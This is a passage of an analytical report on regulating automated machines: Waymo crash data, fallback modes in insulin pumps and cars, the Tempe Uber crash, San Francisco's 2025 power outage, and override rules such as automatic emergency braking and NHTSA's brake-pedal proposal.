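The best outside check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The 68% figure is based on 64 crashes and has an uncertainty interval of roughly 59% to 75%. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

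Swiss Re, a reinsurer, worked with Waymo on a third comparison, using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population.

All three comparisons are about Waymo, and a good result for Waymo is not evidence that a competitor's software is safe. IIHS notes that other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates.

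*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) works around the missing mileage by examining what kinds of crashes driverless cars have. It compares federal reports from every operator with a national sample of human crashes from 2021 to 2024. The share of crashes in which one car turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it from behind (a ratio of 0.121, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.23), while human drivers hit and were hit equally often.

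Waymo's own figures have the same pattern. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate, but 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 169 expected. Jang points out that abrupt braking could cause other drivers to hit an automated car more often, though he found no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact.

### Whether the comparison is fair

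**The choice of benchmark.** The average driver is a lower standard than Britain's "careful and competent" one. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The size of the reduction is a stronger defence than either argument. If careful drivers had half the average injury-crash rate, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs, and they would need less than a fifth of the average rate to beat it. Newer cars are also a stricter benchmark, but against vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions in the Swiss Re study fall only to 86% and 90%.

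The local benchmark has a larger effect. Waymo's injury-crash rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Phoenix (0.56), but the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix because the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco. For police-reportable crashes, IIHS found a smaller reduction in San Francisco (35%) than in Phoenix. The two analyses differ in outcome, period and method, so both could be right. A regulator in a new city should not assume that either city's percentage will apply there.

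Crash comparisons can also mislead by mixing units. Police data for 2022 contain 5.9 million crashes but 10.5 million crashed vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles per mile with human crashes per mile makes the human rate look little more than half as high as it should be.

Driverless operators have had to report minor scrapes that most people would never report to the police. NHTSA estimates that 60% of human property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes go unreported. A raw comparison would therefore make Waymo look worse than it is, though too large a correction would overstate its safety. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the unreported 32%. Without that adjustment, its 82% reduction would be about 75%.

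IIHS instead addressed the mismatch by removing automated-vehicle crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported. This left only 22% of the 736 crashes it examined. The method depends on judgement, but its estimate of the reduction in injury crashes was almost the same as Waymo's.

The serious-injury figure is less certain. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. There are three confirmed cases, and three more would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

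Jang found a different weakness in the federal data. Operators write the crash descriptions themselves, and the language model he used to classify them tended to reproduce their framing. Of 26 crashes in which the recorded contact points showed the automated car did the striking, the model classified only seven that way. Tow records are also an unreliable sign of damage, because companies often tow a lightly damaged car that cannot resume driving itself.

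Waymo's results may partly reflect easy roads, because the company decides where its cars go and its cities have little snow. Its benchmark leaves out freeways and adjusts for location, which deals with much of Thomas's condition. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the benchmark cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. The results therefore support allowing the cars on city streets in similar weather, but give almost no support for allowing them on freeways or in snow.

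**Empty cars.** A driverless car travelling between rides has nobody inside to injure. Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, against 66% of comparable human ones, and that empty cars explained about 42% of this gap. Jang measured injuries per crash, while Waymo measures injury crashes per mile, so the 42% can't simply be taken off Waymo's reduction. Waymo replies that its count includes anyone hurt in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. The airbag reduction is also 82%, so empty cars probably account for only a small part of the benefit.

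### Why an insulin trial can be small

Control-IQ's main trial had only 168 participants because its main outcome, time in range, can be measured in everyone who wears a sensor, unlike a rare event. Readings every five minutes for six months come to about 52,000 per person. Each reading is close to the one before, so they are not independent, but together they measure that person's average precisely.

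The comparison group shows what would have happened without automation. If time in range varies between people with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, then with 112 people in one group and 56 in the other, the standard error of the difference is 12 × √(1/112 + 1/56), or about 2 points. The 95% confidence interval then extends about 4 points either side of the measured difference. The trial found a difference of about 12 points, which is far too large to attribute to chance.

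Researchers need fewer patients if they compare each one with her own earlier results or have her try both systems, because differences between patients then largely cancel out. This is why the trial of a fully closed loop could be informative with 26 adults.

An insulin trial, like a robotaxi fleet, can produce too little data to rule out rare harms. None of the 112 Control-IQ users had severe low blood sugar in six months, so the upper bound on the six-month rate, by the rule of three, is about 2.7%, or one user in 37. If the FDA-ordered follow-up study of 1,354 users also had no cases, the bound would be about 0.2% over a year.

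Car developers can measure some things continuously too, such as how hard a car brakes or how closely it follows the car ahead. A regulator would first need to know how well those measures predict injuries, much as the FDA wanted better evidence that time in range predicts patients' health.

### How much safer than a person

The case for a low threshold is that people would die in preventable crashes during the wait for a safer car. Crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013. If driverless cars had covered a tenth of the miles with a death rate only 10% below that of human drivers, about 330 of those people would have lived. At that rate, waiting five years for a better car would mean more than 1,600 additional deaths. Waymo cites a RAND modelling study which found that deploying a marginally safer system early prevented more harm than waiting years for a much safer one. Jonathan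 Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, analysed Waymo's data up to mid-2025, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025) presents his findings as a case for treating the cars as a public health breakthrough.

This argument is hard to fault if the regulator knows that the cars are slightly safer, but in practice nobody could know that. Showing a 20% reduction in deaths takes 11 billion miles of driving, so the cars of a company with a modest record may be slightly safer than human drivers or slightly more dangerous. One reason to require a large margin is that it is easier to detect.

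A second reason is that errors are correlated across a fleet because its cars share the same software. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), Waymo recently recalled thousands of vehicles after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars have also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses.

A safety record is also weaker evidence when vehicles can fail together. A fleet that has a 1% chance each year of a fault that kills 1,000 people, and otherwise kills nobody, causes an average of ten deaths a year but has an 82% chance of causing none in 20 years. Millions of uneventful miles are therefore little evidence against a fault that appears only when an unusual condition affects the whole fleet at once.

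Driverless cars may also harm different people than human drivers do. A drunk driver who dies in a crash took a risk that a child leaving a school bus did not. So far, Waymo's figures are reassuring for the broad groups it reports, with 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists. Regulators should still ask for results by group, because a lower total could hide more deaths among children.

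The argument from trust is weaker. A shocking death could turn the public against a technology that saves lives overall, which is a reason for caution even if one cares only about total deaths. But nobody can predict how large that reaction would be, and a regulator could use the same argument to justify almost any delay.

For Waymo's service on city streets, the dispute hardly matters for injuries, because even the low end of the interval is a 79% reduction. It matters a great deal for a company that has driven few miles, which cannot show a large margin before it has carried passengers. Kalra and Paddock mention a non-inferiority test, which a machine passes if it is no more than a set amount worse than people. This test can take fewer miles. Passing it might be enough for a few dozen cars, but a fleet of thousands should have to show a clear improvement, because a single shared fault would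 put far more people at risk.

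## Deciding what the machine does when it reaches its limits

Waymo's safety record comes from ordinary days on city streets, so it is weak evidence of what its cars will do when a whole district loses power. Anyone permitting a machine to act alone also has to judge its fallback, which is what it does when it detects a fault or reaches its operating limits. The machine can hand control to a person, continue in a reduced mode, or stop.

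| Fallback | What must be true for it to be safe |
|---|---|
| Hand control to a person | Someone is present and able to take over, with enough warning to understand the situation before acting |
| Continue in a reduced mode | The simpler mode does not need the part that failed, and stays safe for as long as the fault may last |
| Stop | The patient or the surroundings can tolerate a stop until someone deals with it |

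Like a request for remote help, each of these fallbacks depends on the machine detecting the problem. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a Waymo car that met a rolling roadblock, in which a police car weaves across every lane to hold back traffic. The Waymo tried to drive past instead of using its fallback, so the quality of the fallback made no difference.

### Fallback modes in medical devices

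FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure something in the patient's body and adjust treatment automatically. Insulin systems, ventilators and anaesthesia machines can work this way. The guidance defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. Its recommendations are not binding, and manufacturers can propose another approach.

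The FDA groups the hazards by where they arise. Patients respond differently to the same dose, and one patient's response can change with illness, a meal or another drug. In the device, a sensor may misread, a pump may deliver the wrong amount, or the parts may lose their connection to each other. Users can also become a hazard, because automation turns them from active operators into passive ones.

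Automation bias is the tendency to believe an automated system without checking it, as when a nurse accepts a false number on a screen. Complacency means monitoring the system less often or less carefully because one no longer suspects an error, as when a nurse stops looking at the screen. A louder alarm might get the complacent nurse to look again, but it will not help the nurse who accepts the false number if the alarm depends on that same number.

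The FDA also warns about skill degradation. A patient whose pump has set her doses for five years may have to work them out herself when it fails.

A device working properly can hide the need for a person to step in. Suppose a patient is bleeding internally while a machine keeps her blood pressure up with drugs. Her pressure looks normal, so no alarm sounds, and the staff may learn of the bleeding only when the machine reaches its maximum dose. The FDA therefore recommends that devices display how much treatment they are giving and warn users as they approach their safe operating limits.

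When a fallback needs a human response, FDA asks designers to consider the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls. If the label tells users to recognise a danger and intervene, the maker should supply test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard. FDA also suggests practice sessions in which trainees experience automation failures and their own complacency.

The guidance gives no specific recommendations on machine learning. FDA advises makers to discuss such designs with the agency, and asks them to describe the model, how they trained it and how well the training data represent the intended patients. It does not specify how a learned controller should detect that a patient is unlike anyone in those data, which is when the controller may most need a fallback. The robot that removed rabbits' appendixes, for example, carried on even when its starting position was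 partly outside its training examples.

### Omnipod 5 without its sensor

Omnipod 5, an insulin system made by Insulet, has a reduced mode that needs no immediate human response. FDA cleared its dosing software in January 2022. The clearance documents, reproduced by Innolitics, describe this sequence:

1. In normal operation, the program calculates a dose every five minutes, aiming for a glucose target that the user has set between 110 and 150 mg/dL.
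2. If no sensor data arrive for 20 minutes, the system enters a state called Automated: Limited.
3. In this state, the user receives no more than her preset background insulin.
4. When a valid glucose reading arrives, full automation resumes.

The 20-minute limit is a compromise. The program would switch modes every time the wireless signal dropped briefly if the limit were much shorter, and would rely on old readings if it were longer. When glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, a 20-minute-old reading is 40 mg/dL too high.

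The reduced mode does not need the sensor, but how long it stays safe depends on the preset rate. Suppose a patient has a cold, and the program has been giving her 1.2 units an hour instead of her preset 0.8. If the sensor fails for six hours overnight, the pump returns to the preset rate and she receives 2.4 units less than she needs. If each unit lowers her glucose by 50 mg/dL, it would eventually be about 120 mg/dL too high, which is a problem but usually not an emergency.

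The opposite error is more dangerous. If her preset rate was 1.2 units an hour and she needed only 0.8, six hours at the preset rate could lower her glucose by about 120 mg/dL. If she started at 150, she would fall to about 30, which could kill her. This is presumably why Omnipod 5 treats the preset rate as a maximum, so it can give less.

An outdated preset rate is also easy to miss, because the program corrects for it every five minutes while the sensor works. Patients and clinicians need to keep the rate up to date even though the pump rarely uses it.

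FDA recommends that a device ask the user about any treatment she gave while automation was off before it resumes. For example, an insulin pump has no record of an injection from a pen and could add a second dose on top.

In the 240-participant trial behind the clearance, one person developed ketoacidosis after a suspected failure at the infusion site, where insulin enters the body. The reduced mode cannot help with that fault. The sensor still works and shows glucose rising, so the program commands more insulin, but the insulin may not reach the patient until somebody notices the problem and replaces the site.

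### Handing a car back to its driver

When a Level 3 car issues a takeover request, the person in the driver's seat may be reading or watching a film. They have to look up, understand the traffic and decide what to do before they can drive safely.

*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or another device. Some drivers take much longer than the average. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 people in a simulator at 70 miles an hour took from about 2 to 26 seconds to take over when asked to do so in non-urgent conditions.

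Studies usually measure takeover time up to the moment the driver steers, brakes or presses a button. A driver can do any of these without understanding the scene, so a short takeover time does not mean the handover was safe.

Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, a car must start bringing itself to a stop if the driver does not respond to a request to take over, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request unless there is a severe fault. Ten seconds is ample for the average driver in the experiments but too short for the slowest. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car travels about 360 metres in that time. The automated system has to keep driving safely throughout, so a handover works only for problems that leave it able to do so.

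### The test driver in Tempe

A Level 3 driver at least receives a request. A safety operator in a test car often has to notice the failure without one.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The driving system could not determine whether Herzberg was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to brake safely.

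The operator had been driving for about 19 minutes. The NTSB found from the car's data that she began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. At that speed, the car covered 21 metres in the last 1.2 seconds and 35 centimetres in the last 0.02 seconds.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and inadequate measures against their complacency. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, according to the findings quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News.

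In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects to naming the operator as the probable cause. He argues that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after the car had completed the test route 72 times without trouble.

Both could be right. An attentive person might have saved Herzberg, but Uber had little reason to expect attention after 72 uneventful trips. Green's point matters more to whoever grants permission, because they have to decide beforehand whether the arrangement will work. A company that relies on a human monitor should measure whether that person is watching, for example with a gaze-tracking camera, and the car should stop when they look away for too long.

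### When stopping does harm

When an automated vehicle cannot continue, it must reach a stable state, usually a stop, that engineers call a minimal risk condition. The term can mislead, because the risk of stopping depends on where the vehicle is and what it was doing.

The longer an insulin pump stays stopped, the greater the danger. Medtronic's early suspending pump had a two-hour limit, which kept a pause from lasting all night if the user didn't respond.

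A surgical robot may stop at a bad moment. If it stops halfway through milling a cavity in bone, the surgeon can probably finish by hand, provided she has the instruments and still has the skill. A robot that stops between stitches leaves a gap in the bowel, and one that stops while gripping an artery may also be in the surgeon's way. In the rabbit experiment, the robot stopped before its arm had touched any tissue, which is about the easiest case to handle.

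FDA recommends that a fallback mode never make it harder for the user to take over safely. The agency wrote this for closed-loop treatment devices, but it suits surgical robots equally well. A robot inside a patient therefore needs a more specific instruction than "stop". The maker should specify whether the robot keeps its grip, whether it switches off its cutting tool, and how the surgeon can remove the arm.

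A stopped car can block a lane, but moving to the kerb is not always safer. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian while pulling over.

### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic signals. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing. Waymo told the state regulator that the cars wait for an answer, which usually comes promptly.

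The arrangement worked for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. City officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Other accounts refer to more than 1,500 stalled cars, but that figure is probably the number of stoppages, since a later estimate put Waymo's entire fleet around San Francisco at just over 1,200.

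KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. A calculation with invented times illustrates how such a system fails. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 operators can handle 140 requests a minute. They keep up at 130 requests a minute, but at 200 the backlog grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, some of them blocking others, and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach an operator.

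Robotaxis blocked one another that evening. Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately. The outage also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters going to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to testimony in The Voice of San Francisco, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. The effects may have been larger, since San Francisco told the regulator that its records could not show all of them.

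Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He said the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and he thought the company should have suspended service earlier. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Waymo has since added a way to notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without requesting confirmation. This removes the bottleneck by giving the cars more authority, which calls for evidence that they can cross safely alone.

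Waymo's best evidence is that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day without incident. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the incident rate at about one in 2,300 crossings. But a human had confirmed some of those crossings, so the bound does not apply directly to cars that no longer request confirmation.

### The regulator's letter and the new deadlines

By the summer of 2026, NHTSA had concluded that the trouble extended beyond power cuts. In its 8 July letter to developers, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders, including by blocking ambulances and firefighters. The agency called the failure to detect and respond to emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that such scenes are rare edge cases.

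That classification matters because a company can ask for patience over an event no one could reasonably have foreseen, but fires and road accidents happen every day in any large city. Holland & Knight notes on Mondaq, however, that the letter set no performance standard and named no company. The letter called developers to meetings by the end of July to present their solutions, and warned that NHTSA would use its existing enforcement powers against those that did not address significant safety concerns.

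California has set firmer deadlines. Since 1 July 2026, a state law has required robotaxi operators to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* describes a later law, which takes effect in July 2028 and introduces penalties for blocking emergency vehicles for more than 30 minutes. It also requires operators to tell the authorities where their cars are during a system-wide failure and to have local technicians who can help at the scene.

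Thirty minutes is a long time for a patient in an ambulance, so the penalty is a weak safeguard by itself. Firefighters told San Francisco's supervisors that remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled car even after answering the phone, so the technicians may help more than the penalty.

### A test for any fallback

Whoever reviews a fallback can ask who must act, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if they do not.

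| Case | Who must act | How quickly | With what information | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omnipod 5 loses sensor data | Nobody at first; later the user, if data do not return | Within hours | The system's status and her own glucose test | Limited background insulin continues |
| Level 3 car issues a request | Driver | About ten seconds | The warning and the view of the road | The car stops itself |
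| Uber's test car in Tempe | Safety operator | Within seconds | Only what she noticed herself | The car hits the pedestrian |
| Waymo car at a dark signal in 2025 | Remote assistant | Promptly, before traffic builds up | Camera images and the car's question | The car waits in the road |

The maker should support each answer with measurements. When testing whether users have enough time to respond, it should give more weight to the slowest users than to the average, and include people who are asleep, distracted or out of practice if the machine will have such users. When testing whether users have enough information, it should check that they understand what has failed as well as notice the alarm.

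The answers can also change when many machines need help at once. Hundreds of cars waiting at dark junctions can delay an ambulance, while a single one is a nuisance. A company that relies on remote staff should state how many simultaneous requests they can handle, and the lower number at which it will start taking cars off the road.

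## Deciding who prevails when human and machine disagree

Even when a machine is working normally, a person may command one thing while its program calls for another. A driver may keep her foot on the accelerator as her car detects a stopped lorry ahead, or a surgeon may push a saw towards bone outside the planned cut. The designer has to decide in advance who prevails, because there is rarely time to decide during the disagreement.

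There are four basic arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the machine does in a disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The human always prevails | Warns, then carries out the instruction | European speed assistance that only warns |
| The machine may only block | Refuses or limits a command | Dose limits on insulin pumps; boundaries on a surgical saw |
| The machine may act against the human, who can overrule it | Does something the person did not command or has commanded against | Automatic emergency braking; speed assistance that cuts engine power; ground collision avoidance in fighters; MCAS in the Boeing 737 MAX, at least on paper |
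| The human has no means to overrule | Carries on | A robotaxi without pedals, unless its maker gives passengers a stop control that the car must obey |

Guide dogs, one of Mirsky's examples, show the difference between blocking and acting. A dog blocks its handler's command when it refuses to step in front of a car, but when it pulls her away from an obstacle, it briefly takes control of where they both go.

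Blocking a person's action can be dangerous, even though it seems the smaller power because it leaves her where she was. For example, a car that stays stopped because it detects an obstacle ahead may be on a railway crossing.

### What pumps and surgical robots can refuse

The woman using Control-IQ can still give herself a bolus, change the dose that the calculator suggests, cancel an automatic correction or switch the automation off. But the pump will not deliver a bolus above the maximum in its settings, which she and her clinician can adjust within a fixed range.

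The program counts a dose as active for five hours, and she cannot change that setting. Suppose she took six units three hours ago and, for simplicity, that insulin fades evenly over five hours. She would have 2.4 units still active. If she could set the duration to three hours, the program would count none. Its next correction, at the usual 60% share, would then be about 1.4 units too large and would lower her glucose by an extra 72 mg/dL. The fixed setting prevents that error, but patients whose bodies do clear insulin faster can't change it either.

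The iLet gives its user less control. She can choose a higher or lower glucose target and announce a meal, but she cannot specify how many units of insulin it delivers. If she thinks the dose is wrong, her last resort is to disconnect the pump and inject insulin herself, which means giving up the automation.

Some pump users get round such limits by reporting food they haven't eaten. This gets them the insulin, but the program then works from a false record, and a clinician who reads the log later may not realise that the user and the program disagreed. Allowing a small manual dose, recorded as an override, may be safer than a strict limit that people evade with false entries.

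Surgical robots also override the surgeon mostly by blocking movements. With Stryker's Mako, the surgeon moves a saw attached to a robotic arm, and the arm stops the saw at the edge of the planned cut. She can overrule it by revising the plan or using an ordinary saw. The da Vinci robot stops following the surgeon's hands when her head leaves the viewer, so an accidental movement does not reach the patient.

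The da Vinci also counts how many times each instrument has been used and rejects it after a set number of operations, which the hospital cannot change. Intuitive says the limit protects against wear, while companies that refurbish the instruments have argued in court that they stay safe for longer and that the limit protects sales. Anyone reviewing a locked limit should ask for the tests behind it, since a limit meant for safety may still be set at the wrong number.

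### When a car brakes for its driver

Automatic emergency braking goes further than refusal, because the car does something its driver has not commanded. NHTSA issued the US rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, in 2024. A compliant car works in three steps.

1. Its sensors detect a vehicle or pedestrian ahead, and its software estimates whether a collision is coming.
2. It sounds a warning and shows a steady red symbol, which the rule text in the eCFR places close to the driver's forward line of sight.
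3. If a collision is imminent and the driver has not braked, the car applies the brakes. If she has braked too gently, it adds force, as NHTSA explains in the final rule.

The car must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, according to Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. It must also brake at up to 90 mph for an imminent collision with a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian, even where it can only reduce the force of the impact. It must detect pedestrians both in daylight and in the dark.

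How the driver overrides automatic braking depends on the model. In many cars, pressing the accelerator hard or turning the wheel firmly cancels it. UN Regulation No. 152, which covers these systems in Europe and elsewhere, requires a way for the driver to interrupt the braking and accepts any deliberate action that indicates the driver is aware of the emergency. The weakness of this test is that a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake also presses it hard, which can cancel the braking by accident.

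The US rule on automatic emergency braking restricts switches that turn the system off. It makes an exception for police vehicles, which a workshop may modify so that officers can disable the system temporarily, according to CustomsMobile's *Automatic emergency braking*. Police drivers sometimes need to make contact with another vehicle on purpose, and automatic braking would prevent this.

The automatic emergency braking rule is not yet in force. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031 and giving small manufacturers until September 2032. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* treats the change as settled, but the 2029 date stands until NHTSA issues a final rule. The proposal would also add a procedure for checking that a car detects faults in its braking system and alerts the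 driver.

NHTSA based the proposal partly on preliminary tests in which 2025 models performed poorly at high speed and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. The agency had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. At that rate, a two-year delay could result in about 720 additional deaths, or fewer if manufacturers improve their brakes in the meantime.

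The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents manufacturers, sued in January 2025 to block the emergency braking rule, arguing that available technology could not practically meet it, and the case is still pending, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. The group predicts that the rule will cause erratic braking that confuses drivers. It does not object to emergency braking as such, and twenty manufacturers had already fitted some version of it to at least 95% of their vehicles by the end of 2023.

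The main difficulty is the car's speed, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 8 metres to stop from 25 mph and 48 metres from 62 mph. To avoid a stationary car at the higher speed, the system must start braking six times further away, where its sensors are less reliable and an attentive driver may be about to steer round the obstacle. Braking earlier can therefore prevent more crashes, but the system will also brake unnecessarily more often.

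False braking happens. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that the agency has been investigating certain Freightliner lorries since 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with nothing in the road. Some of the lorries stopped completely in a travel lane. In a separate consultation, truckers described braking triggered by the shadow of an overpass. The 18 complaints don't show how common the fault is, and lorries brake differently from cars. A manufacturer that asks for a later or weaker trigger should have to publish its rate of false braking per million miles, so the regulator can compare it with the crashes prevented.

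### When a car objects to its driver's speed

The European Union's rule on intelligent speed assistance gives the machine much less power. It has applied to newly approved models since July 2022 and to every new car since July 2024. The car works out the speed limit from road signs, map data or both, and responds when the driver exceeds it.

The manufacturer chooses how the car responds when the driver exceeds the speed limit. The car may show a warning and then sound an alert or vibrate, push the accelerator pedal back against the driver's foot, or gradually reduce engine power. Only the last option slows the car without the driver's cooperation, and she can override it by pressing the pedal harder. She can also switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time she starts the car. Under EU law, the system must not affect the driver's ability to exceed the limit.

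A stronger system would probably prevent more speeding. But the car may have read a sign meant for a slip road, or its map may be out of date, and a car held to 30 mph on a motorway would be a hazard. The danger is also less urgent than in emergency braking. A car travelling at 62 mph, 48 metres from a stationary lorry, has less than two seconds before impact, whereas a car five miles an hour over the limit may be in no immediate danger. Together, the two rules roughly follow the sensible principle of giving the machine more force when it has better evidence of imminent harm.

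Letting drivers switch the system off means that those who always do so get no benefit from it. Having it turn back on each time the car starts is a compromise, since drivers can still overrule it but must do so on every journey.

### Taking away the brake pedal

The federal brake standard, which dates from 1995, still requires a brake pedal, even in a car that never has a human driver. On 26 June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for vehicles built without manual driving controls, but it has not yet adopted the change. The agency extended the comment period to 26 August, by which time the public had filed 61 comments, according to The Brake Report (2026).

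Under NHTSA's proposed changes to brake requirements, a driverless car would have to stop within the same distance as any other. The test would start when the driving system sends its electronic command, because there would be no pedal press to measure from, as Crowell explains on Mondaq. Equipment on board would have to be able to apply the brakes, so a car could not depend entirely on an outside signal. A brake warning light would have to be visible from every seat. Existing rules would still apply to cars with manual controls, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*.

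The agency argues that the old rule obstructs new designs and that a pedal is a safety risk, because a passenger could override the driving system by accident, as Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains, or on purpose. For example, a child could slide off the seat on a busy road and land on the pedal, making the car brake hard in its lane when the driver behind has no reason to expect it. Thubron, in *Future robotaxis may not need brake pedals under new proposal*, adds that a pedal could give passengers the illusion that they control the vehicle.

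If the car were driving towards a flooded underpass that it had not recognised, a passenger who saw the water could stop it at once with a brake pedal. Whether pedals make passengers safer on balance depends on how often passengers would brake wrongly and how often they would notice a danger that the car had missed. Cars should miss fewer dangers as the software improves, but they still make mistakes that people notice, such as blocking emergency crews.

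An NHTSA spokesperson said in Jalopnik's *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes Will Turn Us All Into Nervous Passengers* that the agency expects manufacturers to give passengers some other way to stop the car, and that the method would probably vary. The agency's proposal doesn't require this. In a footnote that Sidley quotes, NHTSA says it "is taking no position at this time" on how a passenger should direct the car to stop or how the car should respond. For now, the agency would rely on its power to order recalls of defective vehicles, and later it would rely on performance standards it has not yet written.

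AAMVA (2026), which represents motor vehicle and police administrators in the United States and Canada, wants NHTSA to keep manual brakes for emergencies. It also wants rules in place, before anyone removes the brake pedal, on how a passenger's stop control would work alongside the car's own braking. The Transportation Trades Department (2026), a federation of transport unions, asks NHTSA to withdraw the proposal and set enforceable standards for driverless cars before they go on the road.

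AAMVA makes a stronger case about the missing rules than about the pedal. A passenger in a carriage seat may not be able to reach a pedal quickly, and a police officer moving a stalled car would also need to steer it. But without rules, manufacturers could put their stop controls in different places and make them do different things. A passenger in an emergency, or a firefighter leaning through the door, has no time to learn a new system.

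Industry guidance gives some idea of what passengers might command instead. WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles* describes recommendations from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium that every driverless fleet offer an emergency stop, an emergency call or both. The stop brings the car to a controlled halt, after which the company may restart it. The call reaches the company's staff, who can reroute the car or have it pull over. *Passenger initiated Emergency Stop* (2019) gives a cabin fire, violence between passengers and a collapsing bridge as reasons to use the stop, and presumes that any use outside an emergency is misuse.

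A controlled stop is a reasonable division of authority, since the passenger decides that the car will stop and the driving system decides how. It is also safer than a direct brake that a child could press. But the federal proposal allows a car to treat the stop button either as an order or as a request to be weighed against the car's own plan. If the button is only a request, the passenger cannot overrule the car.

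Police can signal to a driverless car, which may not recognise the gesture, or call its operator and ask for the car to be moved. If the car has a steering wheel and pedals, an officer can in principle drive it away once the automation is off. If it has neither, like Zoox's, the officer depends on the company or a tow truck. The operator can usually stop the car even when the passenger and the officer cannot, so a reviewer should ask separately whether each of the three can override it.

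### An aircraft system that pilots accept

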